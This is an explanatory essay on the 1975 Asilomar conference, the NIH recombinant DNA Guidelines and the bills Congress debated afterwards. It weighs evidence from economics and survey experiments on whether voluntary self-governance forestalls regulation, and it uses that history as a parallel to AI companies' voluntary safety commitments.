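# Scientist self-governance as a way to preempt AI regulation

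## Background on Asilomar and on self-governance

Self-governance means that the people who carry out an activity make and apply the rules for it themselves. Its best-known case in science is the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where about 150 people, nearly all of them molecular biologists, agreed on safety rules for their own experiments with recombinant DNA. The US Congress later debated several bills on the subject and passed none. Many historians have since interpreted the conference as forestalling, which means adopting voluntary rules with the aim or effect of keeping lawmakers from acting. Critics now accuse AI companies of doing the same through voluntary commitments (public promises that no law requires them to make), most recently the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. Whether the accusation is accurate depends a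 good deal on what the biologists did and what kind of rules they ended up with.

### Recombinant DNA and why researchers feared it

Recombinant DNA is DNA assembled in a test tube from pieces of different organisms. Researchers cut the pieces with restriction enzymes, proteins that sever a DNA molecule at particular points. Some of these enzymes leave "sticky" ends that pair with any other end cut by the same enzyme, so frog DNA can join bacterial DNA. Maxine Singer, a biochemist who helped to organise the Asilomar conference, described the typical experiment in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (1977). The researcher splices a fragment of foreign DNA into a vector, either a virus or a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry apart from their chromosome). A host cell then takes up the combined molecule and copies it as the cell multiplies.

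The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that grows fast and that geneticists knew well. Other strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and can trade genes with bacteria that cause disease. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to splice bacterial genes into SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and to put the hybrid into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, heard of this from Berg's student Janet Mertz. He telephoned Berg to object that the bacterium, if it escaped, might carry tumour-virus genes into people's intestines and spread them from there. Berg put off the *E. coli* step that autumn.

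*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), an essay based on the conference tapes, archives and interviews, gives the fullest account of these events. Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, from 1975 to 1981, and he issued the rules that followed the conference. His essay also shows that there was little evidence of danger. Several million people had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, and when specialists reviewed the data in January 1973 they found no sign of a change in cancer rates, but nobody could rule out the hazard. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) points out that most of the early gene-splicers had trained in biochemistry or molecular biology and knew little about protecting themselves from germs, and that the warnings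 came from colleagues with a background in microbiology.

### The 1974 letter and the moratorium

In 1973 the technique became much easier. Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanley Cohen of Stanford used a single enzyme to join two plasmids, each carrying resistance to a different antibiotic, and inserted the result into *E. coli*. Boyer described the work that June at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a research meeting in New Hampshire. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 17 April 1974.

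Their answer, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), appeared in *Science* on 26 July 1974 with eleven signatures. The signatories asked scientists throughout the world to join them in a temporary moratorium on two types of experiment. The first was building plasmids that might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second was linking DNA from tumour viruses, or any other animal viruses, to DNA that copies itself in a cell. They asked only for careful thought before experiments that spliced ordinary animal DNA into bacteria. They also asked the director of NIH to set up an advisory committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. They conceded that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

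The moratorium covered part of the field, and the signatories provided for no inspections or penalties, but it seems to have held. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls it "universally observed". That is a strong claim, since nobody was responsible for checking compliance, but individual cases support it. Roy Curtiss, then at the University of Alabama, sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum in which he pledged to stop experiments already under way. In France, according to Fredrickson, the state research agency imposed a similar halt through its review of grants, so government funding already backed scientists' restraint there.

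### The conference of 24–27 February 1975

The meeting took place at the Asilomar conference centre in Pacific Grove, California, and NIH was its main funder. Berg drew up the final invitation list, which had about 90 Americans and 60 people from twelve other countries. Other accounts put the number of scientists nearer 140. A few lawyers attended, along with sixteen journalists who had promised not to file stories until the meeting ended. No members of the public took part, which became a lasting complaint. Curtiss later told Greenfieldboyce (2025), a reporter for the US broadcaster NPR, that the scientists "were essentially evaluating their own work and its impact on society".

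Technical talks took up most of the first three days, and agreement looked doubtful. On Tuesday, a panel on plasmids proposed an elaborate classification of experiments. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate in genetics, said he worried that such recommendations might end up "crystallizing into legislation". James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, called for ending the moratorium without the panel's categories, and Singer asked him what had changed in six months.

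The lawyers spoke on the Wednesday evening. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained negligence and strict liability to the scientists and suggested that the US secretary of labor might gain authority over their experiments. Alexander Capron, another law professor, told them that public and governmental bodies would insist on a say. In an interview with Michigan Public (2025), Capron recalled the lawyers' warning that if scientists did not take the lead, less well-informed outsiders would step in. In Fredrickson's account, the session made the scientists more determined to show the world that they could finish what they had started.

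The organising committee wrote through the night and handed out a draft statement on Thursday morning, with a noon deadline. Berg hoped to avoid formal votes, but Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, forced one on the central point: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." An overwhelming majority agreed. In the closing minutes, Berg asked for a show of hands on the whole statement as a provisional text. Those present counted four or five votes against, including those of Watson, Lederberg and Cohen, who protested that he could not support wording he had not seen. The conference lifted the moratorium for most work but kept a ban on the experiments that seemed most dangerous.

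### Physical and biological containment

The safeguards relied on containment, which meant using barriers to keep new organisms inside the laboratory. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) wrote in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that the strength of the barrier should match the estimated risk, and that standards should start high and change as knowledge improved.

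Physical containment depends on rooms, equipment and habits. At the "minimal" level it meant laboratory coats, prompt disinfection and no eating at the bench. At the "high" level it meant air locks, negative air pressure, showers on the way out and treatment of all exhaust air and waste. There were "low" and "moderate" levels in between. Biological containment uses a host bacterium too delicate to survive outside the laboratory and a vector that can grow only in that host, so an escaped organism should die out.

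The organisers expected biological barriers to improve safety by "many orders of magnitude", but in February 1975 scientists were still building the crippled strains that would provide those barriers. In the meantime, the statement ruled out cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of any culture able to make a harmful product.

### The NIH Guidelines

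The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), which NIH had created in response to the 1974 letter, met for the first time on 28 February 1975, the day after the conference closed. It adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal support. Over the next sixteen months the committee debated three drafts of more permanent rules, and on 23 June 1976 Fredrickson released the NIH Guidelines. They were stricter than the Asilomar terms, as NIH (1976) stressed in announcing them.

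The guidelines turned the conference's broad categories into two containment scales and assigned every permitted experiment a level on each. Physical containment ran from P1, standard microbiological practice, to P4, an isolated maximum-security laboratory. Biological containment with *E. coli* ran from EK1, the ordinary laboratory strain with existing vectors, through EK2, a weakened system that had passed laboratory tests, to EK3, a weakened system that had also passed tests in animals. Cloning random fragments of bird DNA required P3 and EK2. Cloning those of primate DNA, which might harbour viruses able to infect people, required either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2. By January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval, so in practice the primate work could be done only in the few P4 laboratories, as Singer noted. The guidelines also barred several kinds of experiment, including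 any deliberate release of a recombinant organism into the environment.

NIH enforced the guidelines through its grant system. A scientist applying for money had to estimate the hazard of the planned work and state the precautions. The scientist's institution had to set up a biohazard committee, which inspected and certified the facilities. NIH's study sections, the panels of scientists who judge grant applications, then reviewed the estimate and the certificate, and could refer disputes they could not settle to RAC. These requirements applied to NIH's own laboratories and its roughly 25,000 grantees and contractors. Other federal agencies, including the National Science Foundation and the Department of Defense, soon applied the same rules to the researchers they funded. Compliance was voluntary for privately funded laboratories. The guidelines had no statutory basis, as the Congressional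 Research Service (1982) explained to Congress, but agencies could require the researchers they funded to follow them.

NIH has revised the text many times since. It eased the requirements for *E. coli* in January 1979. The *Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1994) superseded all earlier versions but kept the system in force.

### From self-governance to statute

Rules for a risky technology differ in who writes them, who enforces them and the penalty for breaking them. The 1974 moratorium is about as pure a case of self-governance as exists. Working scientists wrote it, their colleagues monitored compliance, and anyone who broke it risked little beyond their reputation. Soft law is a broader category that includes codes, guidelines and standards that set expectations without direct legal force. Either a profession or a government agency can issue it. An agency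 regulation is binding law that officials write under powers given to them by a legislature, and they can punish those who break it. A statute is a law passed by the legislature itself.

| Kind of rule | Who writes it | Who enforces it | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-governance (the 1974 moratorium) | The people who do the work | Their peers | Reputation |
| Soft law in general | Professional bodies, standards groups or agencies | No court directly; sometimes a funder or customer | Reputation, sometimes money or business |
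| NIH Guidelines | RAC, with the NIH director's approval | University committees and NIH reviewers | Possibly the laboratory's grant |
| Agency regulation | Officials with delegated powers | Inspectors, then courts | Fines, orders to stop work, loss of a licence |
| Statute | The legislature | Prosecutors, agencies and courts | Whatever the law provides, up to prison |

The NIH Guidelines combined self-governance with government regulation. Scientists largely wrote them. Eight of RAC's fourteen members in July 1976 had taken part in the Asilomar conference, including the chairman, DeWitt Stetten, and Waclaw Szybalski, one of those who had voted against the provisional statement. But a federal official issued the Guidelines, and a federal agency controlled the funding. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*,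 scientists followed them both out of professional obligation and for fear of losing NIH funds. For a university biologist who depended on grants, that threat could be as strong a deterrent as a fine. A company that funded its own research faced no such threat, so for it the Guidelines were close to pure self-governance.

In early 1977, Representative Richard Ottinger proposed requiring strict adherence to the NIH Guidelines, with fines of up to $50,000 and imprisonment for violations (Distillations, *An Absolute Good?*, 2025). His proposal would have kept the same laboratory precautions but changed who could enforce them and the penalties for violating them.

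### Why the precedent has returned with AI

The parallel with 1974 has become easier to draw because people inside AI companies have started asking for restraint. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. By mid-September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that AI development needs to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). On 5 October, a reader's letter in Newsday's *Musings* (2026) called on AI companies and scientists to organise a meeting like Asilomar. Competition between the companies is a considerable obstacle. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an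 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, Martin doubts that a slowdown is likely while the companies' incentives compete. The employees' statement describes intense pressure on each company not to slow down alone, whereas Berg's group had asked colleagues to stop and they did. Even so, one of the employees who signed, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the government gets involved.

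## What it means to preempt regulation

People who accuse scientists or companies of preempting regulation often make several claims at once. They may mean that insiders wrote their own rules to stop a law, that those rules prevented a law, or that a law passed but covered less because of the rules. In the United States, they may also mean federal preemption, the doctrine by which federal law displaces state or local law. Any of these claims can be true without the others, and each needs its own evidence.

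### Four claims and the evidence for each

The best evidence that insiders intended to preempt regulation is what they wrote at the time, such as minutes or letters saying they wanted rules in place before a legislature acted. Timing can also help show intent. If an industry announces a code a week after a committee schedules hearings on a bill, and lets the code lapse once the bill dies, the code and the bill are probably connected. Showing that insiders gained from the absence of a law is not enough, since people often gain from things they did not plan.

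Motives are also usually mixed. Innes and Sam (2008), who studied voluntary cuts in pollution, note that a firm may make them to deter lobbying for tighter standards, avoid liability for future damage, head off a boycott or receive fewer inspections. It may even hope to bring about tighter standards, because these would cost its rivals more than they would cost the firm. From the outside, a firm with that aim could look the same as one trying to forestall a stricter law.

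Whether voluntary rules preempted regulation depends on what would have happened without them. Anyone who claims that they did has to show that a bill had a real chance of passing and that the rules removed that chance. It would be good evidence if legislators who had backed the bill changed sides and gave the rules as their reason. Anyone making the claim also has to rule out other explanations, such as lobbying by opponents, new findings that made the risk look smaller, or a legislative session that ended before the bill could pass. The absence of a statute after scientists adopt voluntary rules proves little by itself, which makes it hard to tell whether such rules stopped the recombinant DNA bills that Congress debated in 1977.

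Voluntary rules can also narrow a law that does pass. To establish this, a historian would compare the final statute with its earlier drafts, looking for duties that were dropped after the voluntary rules appeared or definitions copied from those rules. *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, Loke's research project for the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes a suggestive case. Companies that make synthetic DNA agreed on two private standards, and the US Department of Health and Human Services then published a document that was weaker than either. This is consistent with narrowing, but proof would require something like an earlier, stricter government draft.

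Only federal law can preempt a state's law, so a company's promise or a code written by scientists cannot do so. Whether a federal measure preempts state law depends on its text and how courts read it. Voluntary rules may still support the case for a preemptive federal statute if members of Congress argue that states should stay out because the industry already polices itself.

Economists and political scientists who write about firms "preempting" regulation nearly always mean forestalling it. That can be an aim or an effect, so it matters whether a writer has shown that firms meant to forestall regulation or that they did.

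### A sincere rule and a cynical one

Scientists can preempt regulation without intending to. Suppose that a spill at a university frightens a group of virologists, who write strict rules for their own laboratories without thinking about the legislature. A state senator who has drafted a bill on laboratory safety reads about the rules, decides that the problem is under control and drops the bill. A critic who accused the virologists of scheming against legislation would be wrong about their intent, but if the bill would otherwise have passed, the state has no law because of what they did.

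Now suppose a trade association adopts a code purely to kill a bill, and its minutes record this. A newspaper prints the minutes, and the legislature passes the bill by a wide margin. The association clearly intended to forestall the law, and it failed. But if the bill's drafters, short of time, borrowed the association's definition of a hazardous product, and that definition leaves out half of what its members sell, the association has still narrowed the law. Neither case involves federal preemption.

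Sincerity is also a poor guide to the quality of the rules. The virologists might have overlooked the main danger, and the trade association might have written a demanding code because a weak one would not have convinced anyone. Someone who wants to know whether the public is safe has to examine the rules.

### How voluntary effort can stop a campaign

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) sets out an economic theory of forestalling regulation that later researchers have built on. Supporters of a law must organise, raise money and lobby to get it passed, and they will do so only if the likely gain is worth the money and effort. According to the theory, firms can forestall the law by voluntarily providing enough of what it would bring that the remaining gain no longer justifies a campaign.

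Suppose, for example, that a statute is worth 10 to a campaign group, and that a campaign costs 3 and succeeds half the time. If firms do nothing, campaigning has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 3 = 2, so the group campaigns. Now suppose the firms make a voluntary effort worth v to the group, and would keep it up even if the group campaigned and lost. Winning would then add only 10 − v. The group stops campaigning once 0.5 × (10 − v) ≤ 3, so v = 4 is enough.

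Both sides can benefit. The group gets 4 for certain, compared with an expected 2 if the firms make no voluntary effort and it campaigns. If each unit of benefit costs the firms one unit, they pay 4 instead of facing an even chance of paying 10. So even if firms intended to prevent a law and succeeded, that would not by itself prove that anyone was worse off.

If a statute is worth S, and a campaign for it costs c and succeeds with probability p, the smallest offer from firms that preempts the statute is v = S − c/p. If p × S is no larger than c, firms don't need to offer anything.

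| Situation | Chance of success | Cost of campaign | Smallest offer that stops it | Expected value of campaigning if firms do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Stronger threat of a law | 0.8 | 3 | 6.25 | 5 |
| Weaker threat of a law | 0.3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Costlier campaign | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Firms promise more when the threat of a law is greater. When a campaign's chance of success drops to 0.3, the campaign only breaks even and firms have no law to preempt. Firms also promise less when campaigning becomes more expensive. Under this theory, a firm that makes a bill harder to pass can get away with a smaller promise. Lobbying against a bill and promising good behaviour therefore work together, though people tend to think of them as alternatives.

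Voluntary programmes exist even where a law has little chance of passing. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) offers an explanation for one kind, agreements in which a government gives firms modest technical help and good publicity for reaching environmental goals. Earlier economists had treated these agreements as a cheap way to forestall clumsier regulation. Lyon's more general model shows that governments may also turn to these weak tools when political opposition has already made an environmental tax infeasible. An observer would see a voluntary programme and no tax in both situations, but the programme helped prevent the tax only in the forestalling case.

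The theory also depends on whether the group can check what firms are doing. Suppose the group believes that v is 4 when it is really 1. It doesn't campaign and gets 1, when campaigning would have given it an expected 2.5 (half of 10, plus half of the 1 it would keep after a defeat, minus the cost of 3). The firms have avoided a campaign with an effort of 1 because the group believed it was 4, so they have a reason to exaggerate. A group that suspects this and can't check may disbelieve honest firms too, and then a real offer of 4 would not stop the campaign. Firms that intend to keep their promises therefore have their own reason to want outside inspection.

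Maxwell and colleagues point out an odd feature of this kind of deterrence. In standard economic models, an established firm keeps a newcomer out of its market by making entry less rewarding. Here the firms' voluntary effort makes campaigning more rewarding, because a group that campaigns and loses still gets the benefit of that effort. In the example, an offer of 4 raises the expected value of campaigning from 2 to 4, but it still deters the group because it raises the value of not campaigning by more, from 0 to 4.

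That reasoning holds only if firms cannot easily reverse their effort, as with a filter they have already installed. If they could threaten to withdraw it when a campaign began, campaigning would be worth only 2 again, and an offer of 2 would be enough to prevent it. The group would then be no better off than if the firms had offered nothing and it had campaigned, so a promise that firms can cancel at will is worth less to the public even while they keep it.

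Later theory is less encouraging for campaigners. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models a contest over time between a firm, activists who can start a boycott and, in some versions, a regulator. With no regulator, the firm governs itself to prevent or end boycotts, and having this option hurts the firm and helps the activists. When a regulator is active, the firm governs itself to forestall public regulation, while activists start and prolong boycotts to make regulation more likely. The option of self-governance then benefits the firm and hurts the activists. The paper also identifies a trade-off for society, since self-governance saves administrative costs but causes delay. The simple example above leaves out delay, so it probably overstates the benefits of voluntary effort.

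### The test on toxic emissions

Maxwell and colleagues tested their theory on releases of toxic chemicals in the United States. Nobody can observe the threat of regulation directly, so they used membership in conservation groups as a stand-in, assuming that more members meant a greater threat. They found that increased membership led firms to reduce their toxic releases.

This supports one half of the theory, that firms do more when a law looks more likely. It doesn't show whether the reductions then kept any legislature from acting. Membership is also an imperfect measure of the threat of legislation. A place with many conservationists has more people who might join a boycott, sue over damage or complain to inspectors, and Innes and Sam count each of these as a separate reason to cut pollution, so some of the reductions may have had little to do with the prospect of a new law.

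### Experiments on support for regulation

The other half of the theory, that voluntary effort weakens the demand for a law, is easier to test by experiment. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments on voters, activists and government officials, three groups whose views affect environmental law. The Audubon Society, a bird conservation organisation, helped the researchers reach the activists. The researchers presented each group with voluntary environmental programmes by firms and measured its support for stricter government rules. Relatively modest programmes reduced that support in all three groups, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

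In an article for his university's business school (Stanford GSB 2019), Malhotra wrote that firms may go beyond what the law requires to signal that they are solving the problem and that onerous regulation is unnecessary. One of his examples was that stock exchanges may avert a tax by using circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices swing sharply.

Full participation matters, but if a whole industry gains when lawmakers lose interest, each company would like the others to do the work. A shallow programme can forestall a law if the industry holds its members together, while a much more ambitious programme at a single company may achieve little.

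Two later experiments cast doubt on the size of the effect. For *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023) recruited more than 2,800 people to represent the US population. ESG stands for environmental, social and governance, the label investors use for this sort of corporate effort. In one experiment, some participants read about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste, and all of them gave their views on laws requiring refundable bottle deposits. The pledges made no statistically significant difference to those views. They improved the company's reputation for morality and credibility, but did not make people more likely to follow its advice on how to vote on a bottle law.

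For the other experiment, Kim and colleagues picked conditions in which opinion should move easily. They used neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees, because few people hold firm views about them and because Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect there. Participants read about Walmart's efforts, with an endorsement from the campaign group Friends of the Earth, and then rated three possible laws. Support for regulation went *up* by about 3 points on a 100-point scale, or a seventh of a standard deviation. Two opposing reactions seem to explain why the change was so small. People who read about Walmart's efforts thought the company less likely to oppose regulation, which was associated with more support for a law, but they also thought somebody was already fixing the problem, which was associated with less support.

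A single retailer is a weaker test than a whole industry, so Kim and colleagues also repeated the full-industry experiment of Malhotra and colleagues. They found no effect across the whole sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support for regulation fell by less than 2 points out of 100, a marginally significant result. Each participant responded both with and without the voluntary effort, a change from the original design that may explain part of the difference in results. Even so, a shift of under 2 points would seldom decide whether a bill passes.

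In *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, Dana and Nadler (2019) considered practices that some companies adopt before any law requires them, such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. They set out two opposing hypotheses. Voluntary action might reduce support for legislation because people think companies are managing the problem adequately, or it might raise support. If both reactions occur, the outcome should vary by issue, and an average effect near zero could hide large changes in support in either direction.

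*Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer, 2020) reports a survey of 1,564 people, conducted in connection with a Swiss referendum on how the country's companies behave abroad. About 60% initially supported state intervention. Voluntary action by companies reduced that support, but only credible initiatives reduced it substantially. This fits the worked example, in which a group responds to the effort it believes in.

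In *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, Kolcava (2022) studied how 2,112 Swiss adults responded to companies' environmental claims and to accusations of greenwashing, meaning that the companies were overstating their efforts or lying about them. Some participants read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. Others read about voluntary measures by retailers to reduce plastic packaging, or by car importers to sell more electric vehicles. A further group read the same claims followed by an accusation of greenwashing. Kolcava expected the accusation to make people think less of the companies' efforts and so want more regulation.

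As expected, the accusation led people to think the measures less effective and to see profit and environmental protection as less compatible, but their demand for new law rose only modestly. Kolcava concluded that short-run shifts in public opinion are unlikely to keep companies honest, and that organised petitions and campaigns matter more. He also recommended that public authorities set targets backed by enforceable provisions in case voluntary measures fail. Exposing a false promise may therefore not revive a campaign that the promise stopped, unless an organised group is ready to act on the exposure.

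Public attitudes to AI leave room for either outcome. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 and found strong support for regulation in all of them. When respondents chose between pairs of hypothetical proposals, putting safety ahead of innovation made a proposal about 12 percentage points more likely to win, while giving authority to governments rather than technology firms added only about 3 points. Respondents in the United States, Britain, Germany and China preferred government authority, those in Brazil slightly preferred self-regulation by firms, and those in India and South Africa had no significant preference. People care more about safety than about who provides it, which suggests that a voluntary programme they believed in could satisfy much of the demand for regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg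 did not test whether companies' promises have that effect.

### Legislators and the threat of a law

Public opinion affects whether regulation is forestalled mainly by influencing lawmakers, and fewer experiments involve lawmakers directly. Druckman and Valdes (2018), in *How Private Politics Alters Legislative Responsiveness*, emailed 7,338 state legislators in 48 US states during the summer of 2016 and received 663 responses, some of them from staff. Each respondent read a message from an imaginary constituent who wanted a minimum wage of $15 an hour. One version mentioned a campaign to lobby legislators, another mentioned a campaign to boycott companies until they raised pay, and a third mentioned neither.

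Legislators expected less credit for a change that came through the market. The probability that an average respondent expected voters to give the legislature at least a fair amount of credit was 0.89 after the lobbying message and 0.73 after the boycott message. The effect on lawmaking was less clear. The probability of being at least somewhat likely to sponsor a bill was 0.20 after the lobbying message and 0.15 after the boycott message, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.12). Both messages made sponsorship more likely than the version that named no tactic. Druckman and Valdes suggest that some legislators may want to act before the market settles the details without them. The experiment concerned pressure on companies, and a code that companies had already adopted might affect lawmakers differently. Still, it suggests that change through the market could forestall a law even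 if no one believes the problem has gone away, because politicians may lose interest in a law that would earn them little credit.

Historical cases are a rougher test of whether self-governance needs the threat of regulation. Loke examined six cases in which private actors had tried to manage a technology's risks, chosen from 20 candidates as the most relevant to AI. The prospect of government action seemed to make such efforts more likely, a pattern political scientists call the "shadow of hierarchy". For example, after the anthrax attacks of 2001, new US laws on bioterrorism made further regulation seem possible, and biology journals and makers of synthetic DNA tried to write their own rules.

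The exception is the campaign by the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues in 1939 and 1940 to keep nuclear research out of German hands. They were responding to the war rather than to a threat of regulation. A grave enough danger can apparently push scientists to restrain themselves, as a legal threat would, at least in a field small enough for one person to contact many of its leading figures. Six cases, several of them from biotechnology, are not enough to settle the matter, and Loke acknowledges that the ratings used to select them were subjective and based on an hour or two of reading per case.

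Loke lists Asilomar among the cases where there was a threat of legislation, and describes the wish to avoid regulation by outsiders as a major motive for the conference. This claim is about intent, so it could be true whether Congress was about to legislate or never would have.

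## Whether Asilomar prevented a federal law

The first bill to regulate recombinant DNA research came two years after the Asilomar conference, and many others followed. The usual story about Asilomar is that the scientists wrote rules to keep Congress out, and that Congress stayed out because of the rules. A Distillations podcast episode on the period describes the participants as leaving California confident that they had escaped federal legislation, but their confidence was premature.

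### What the participants wanted

Lederberg's worry about recommendations "crystallizing into legislation" shows that legislation was on people's minds. But he was arguing against the rules, so his remark doesn't prove that their supporters adopted them to avoid legislation.

The supporters' recollections are better evidence. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gathers many of them. Berg told Grace that the threat of badly designed regulation was "some motivation" for the scientists to produce recommendations. He said that after the lawyers' session everybody agreed that the government would impose constraints if the attendees did nothing. He also remembered Brenner warning repeatedly that inaction would look selfish and might lead to legislation. Boyer, who attended the meeting but did not help organise it, thought it was an attempt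 to avoid government regulation and found it self-serving.

Berg and Boyer were speaking years later, when they knew the outcome. Singer wrote at the time, in 1976, that "we are all trying to stop any interest in legislation", which she thought would be inflexible. She clearly wanted to forestall a law, but politicians had begun to take an interest by then, so her comment can't show what she wanted at Asilomar in February 1975.

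The lawyers' session is also weaker evidence than it first appears, because Dworkin mostly talked about laws that already existed. An injured person could sue a researcher, and the Department of Labor could already inspect workplaces and fine employers. Dworkin later recalled that the scientists found points that were elementary to any lawyer "novel, shocking and frightening". Richard Roblin, one of the organisers, noticed that some of them then became more willing to accept a little regulation if it came from NIH, which funded their work. They wanted a say in who would regulate them, which is different from wanting to stop a statute.

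Strong evidence suggests that the organisers cared about safety. Berg had put off his own experiment in 1971, long before anyone in Congress proposed a law. His student Mertz recalled giving up her part in it because she would not accept responsibility for even a tiny chance of disaster. When Baltimore opened the conference, he told participants that the hazards mattered more than the benefits, and according to Fredrickson the organisers had asked speakers to say less about the benefits. People whose main aim was to reassure politicians would probably have emphasised the benefits instead. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at NIH, was the only member of the animal virus panel who insisted on stricter conditions, and a day later the panel endorsed biological as well as physical containment.

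The rules also burdened the people who adopted them. Watson complained that for a couple of years he thought only about regulations and not about science. A group that wanted only to look responsible could have chosen something less demanding.

Still, appearances influenced some decisions. The plasmid panel asked the organisers to publish its full report, and they refused, fearing that it would look like a minority report. The historian Sheldon Krimsky, whom Grace quotes, connects this refusal with Baltimore's warning that scientists would lose control of the issue if they could not agree. Barkstrom, who also appears in Grace's notes, argued in 1985 that a sincere interest in safety had slowly turned into a shield against government regulation. That order fits the record. Concern about safety produced the moratorium and the conference, and the wish to keep outsiders away helped get the participants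 to finish. By 1976 some of them were openly trying to prevent a law.

### How Congress became involved

Senator Edward Kennedy, who chaired the Senate's subcommittee on health, began hearings in April 1975. He complained that the scientists at Asilomar had made public policy and had done so in private. Critics of the guest list shared this objection. But for the next year and a half, most of the pressure came from outside Congress.

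In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson describes the Asilomar agreement as fragile by the spring of 1976. Scientists were becoming less willing to follow the voluntary rules, and opponents in several towns threatened to seek local controls or bans unless federal standards came quickly. He released the NIH Guidelines that June without waiting for the environmental impact statement that federal law seemed to require, because he thought further delay would be worse for both the public and the researchers.

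The argument continued after the Guidelines came out. That summer the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some experiments at Harvard and MIT, and officials held hearings in Ann Arbor, San Diego and New York. In July Kennedy and Senator Jacob Javits asked President Gerald Ford to extend the Guidelines to all research, public and private. A committee of federal agencies studied whether existing laws would allow this and concluded in March 1977 that Congress would have to pass a new law.

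The Guidelines' main gap was that they did not bind privately funded research. Many supporters of a federal law accepted the Guidelines as written and wanted them to apply to everybody.

By then most observers expected a law. Time's *Doomsday* (1977) called federal legislation "impending". *Dealing With Experts*, by Science for the People, a group of radical scientists who had criticised Asilomar, noted that the research was no longer a matter for self-regulation and that Congress and the states were drafting bills. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a history of research pauses, Cook-Deegan recalls that people took the law's passage for granted and were arguing about what it would say.

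Senator Dale Bumpers of Arkansas introduced the first bill in February 1977, and Ottinger introduced a companion in the House. The National Library of Medicine counts at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979, while Cook-Deegan counts sixteen, probably because they cover different periods. Fredrickson also gives twelve, but only for the Ninety-fifth Congress, which sat in 1977 and 1978. Cook-Deegan starts with the two bills already before Congress in early March 1977 and adds fourteen from "the next few years", which could include later Congresses. The library's total and Cook-Deegan's both overstate the number of separate proposals if, like Fredrickson's, they count a Senate bill and its House companion as two.

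### What the bills would have done

The most important bill was S. 1217, which Kennedy introduced on 1 April 1977 on behalf of the Carter administration. Norman Latker, a government patent lawyer, sent its text to universities with his *Letter from Norman J. Latker to Holders of HEW Institutional Patent Agreements* (HEW was the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, which included NIH). Latker called the bill precedent-setting because it would require researchers to register projects before starting them, regardless of who funded the work.

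Under this first version, the secretary of HEW would have adopted the NIH Guidelines, with any changes he thought necessary, as interim standards within 90 days, and then written permanent standards. Nobody could have made or possessed recombinant DNA except in a licensed facility. Inspectors could have entered laboratories, examined records and taken samples, and employers could not have dismissed a worker for reporting a violation.

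Kennedy was dissatisfied with the bill even as he introduced it. He told the Senate that weighing the risks against the benefits was the public's responsibility, and he asked witnesses to consider a commission with a majority of members from outside biomedical research. He also wondered why the bill regulated the production and possession of recombinant DNA but not research itself, and why it did not clearly make breaking the safety standards a ground for losing a licence.

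He then rewrote it to create a federal commission that would have licensed and inspected laboratories, with the power to revoke licences and fine scientists up to $10,000 a day for each violation. These details come from Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* (1977), a hostile article in a libertarian magazine. In Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015), Victor McElheny, who had covered Asilomar for the *New York Times*, compares the proposed commission to the bodies that regulate atomic energy.

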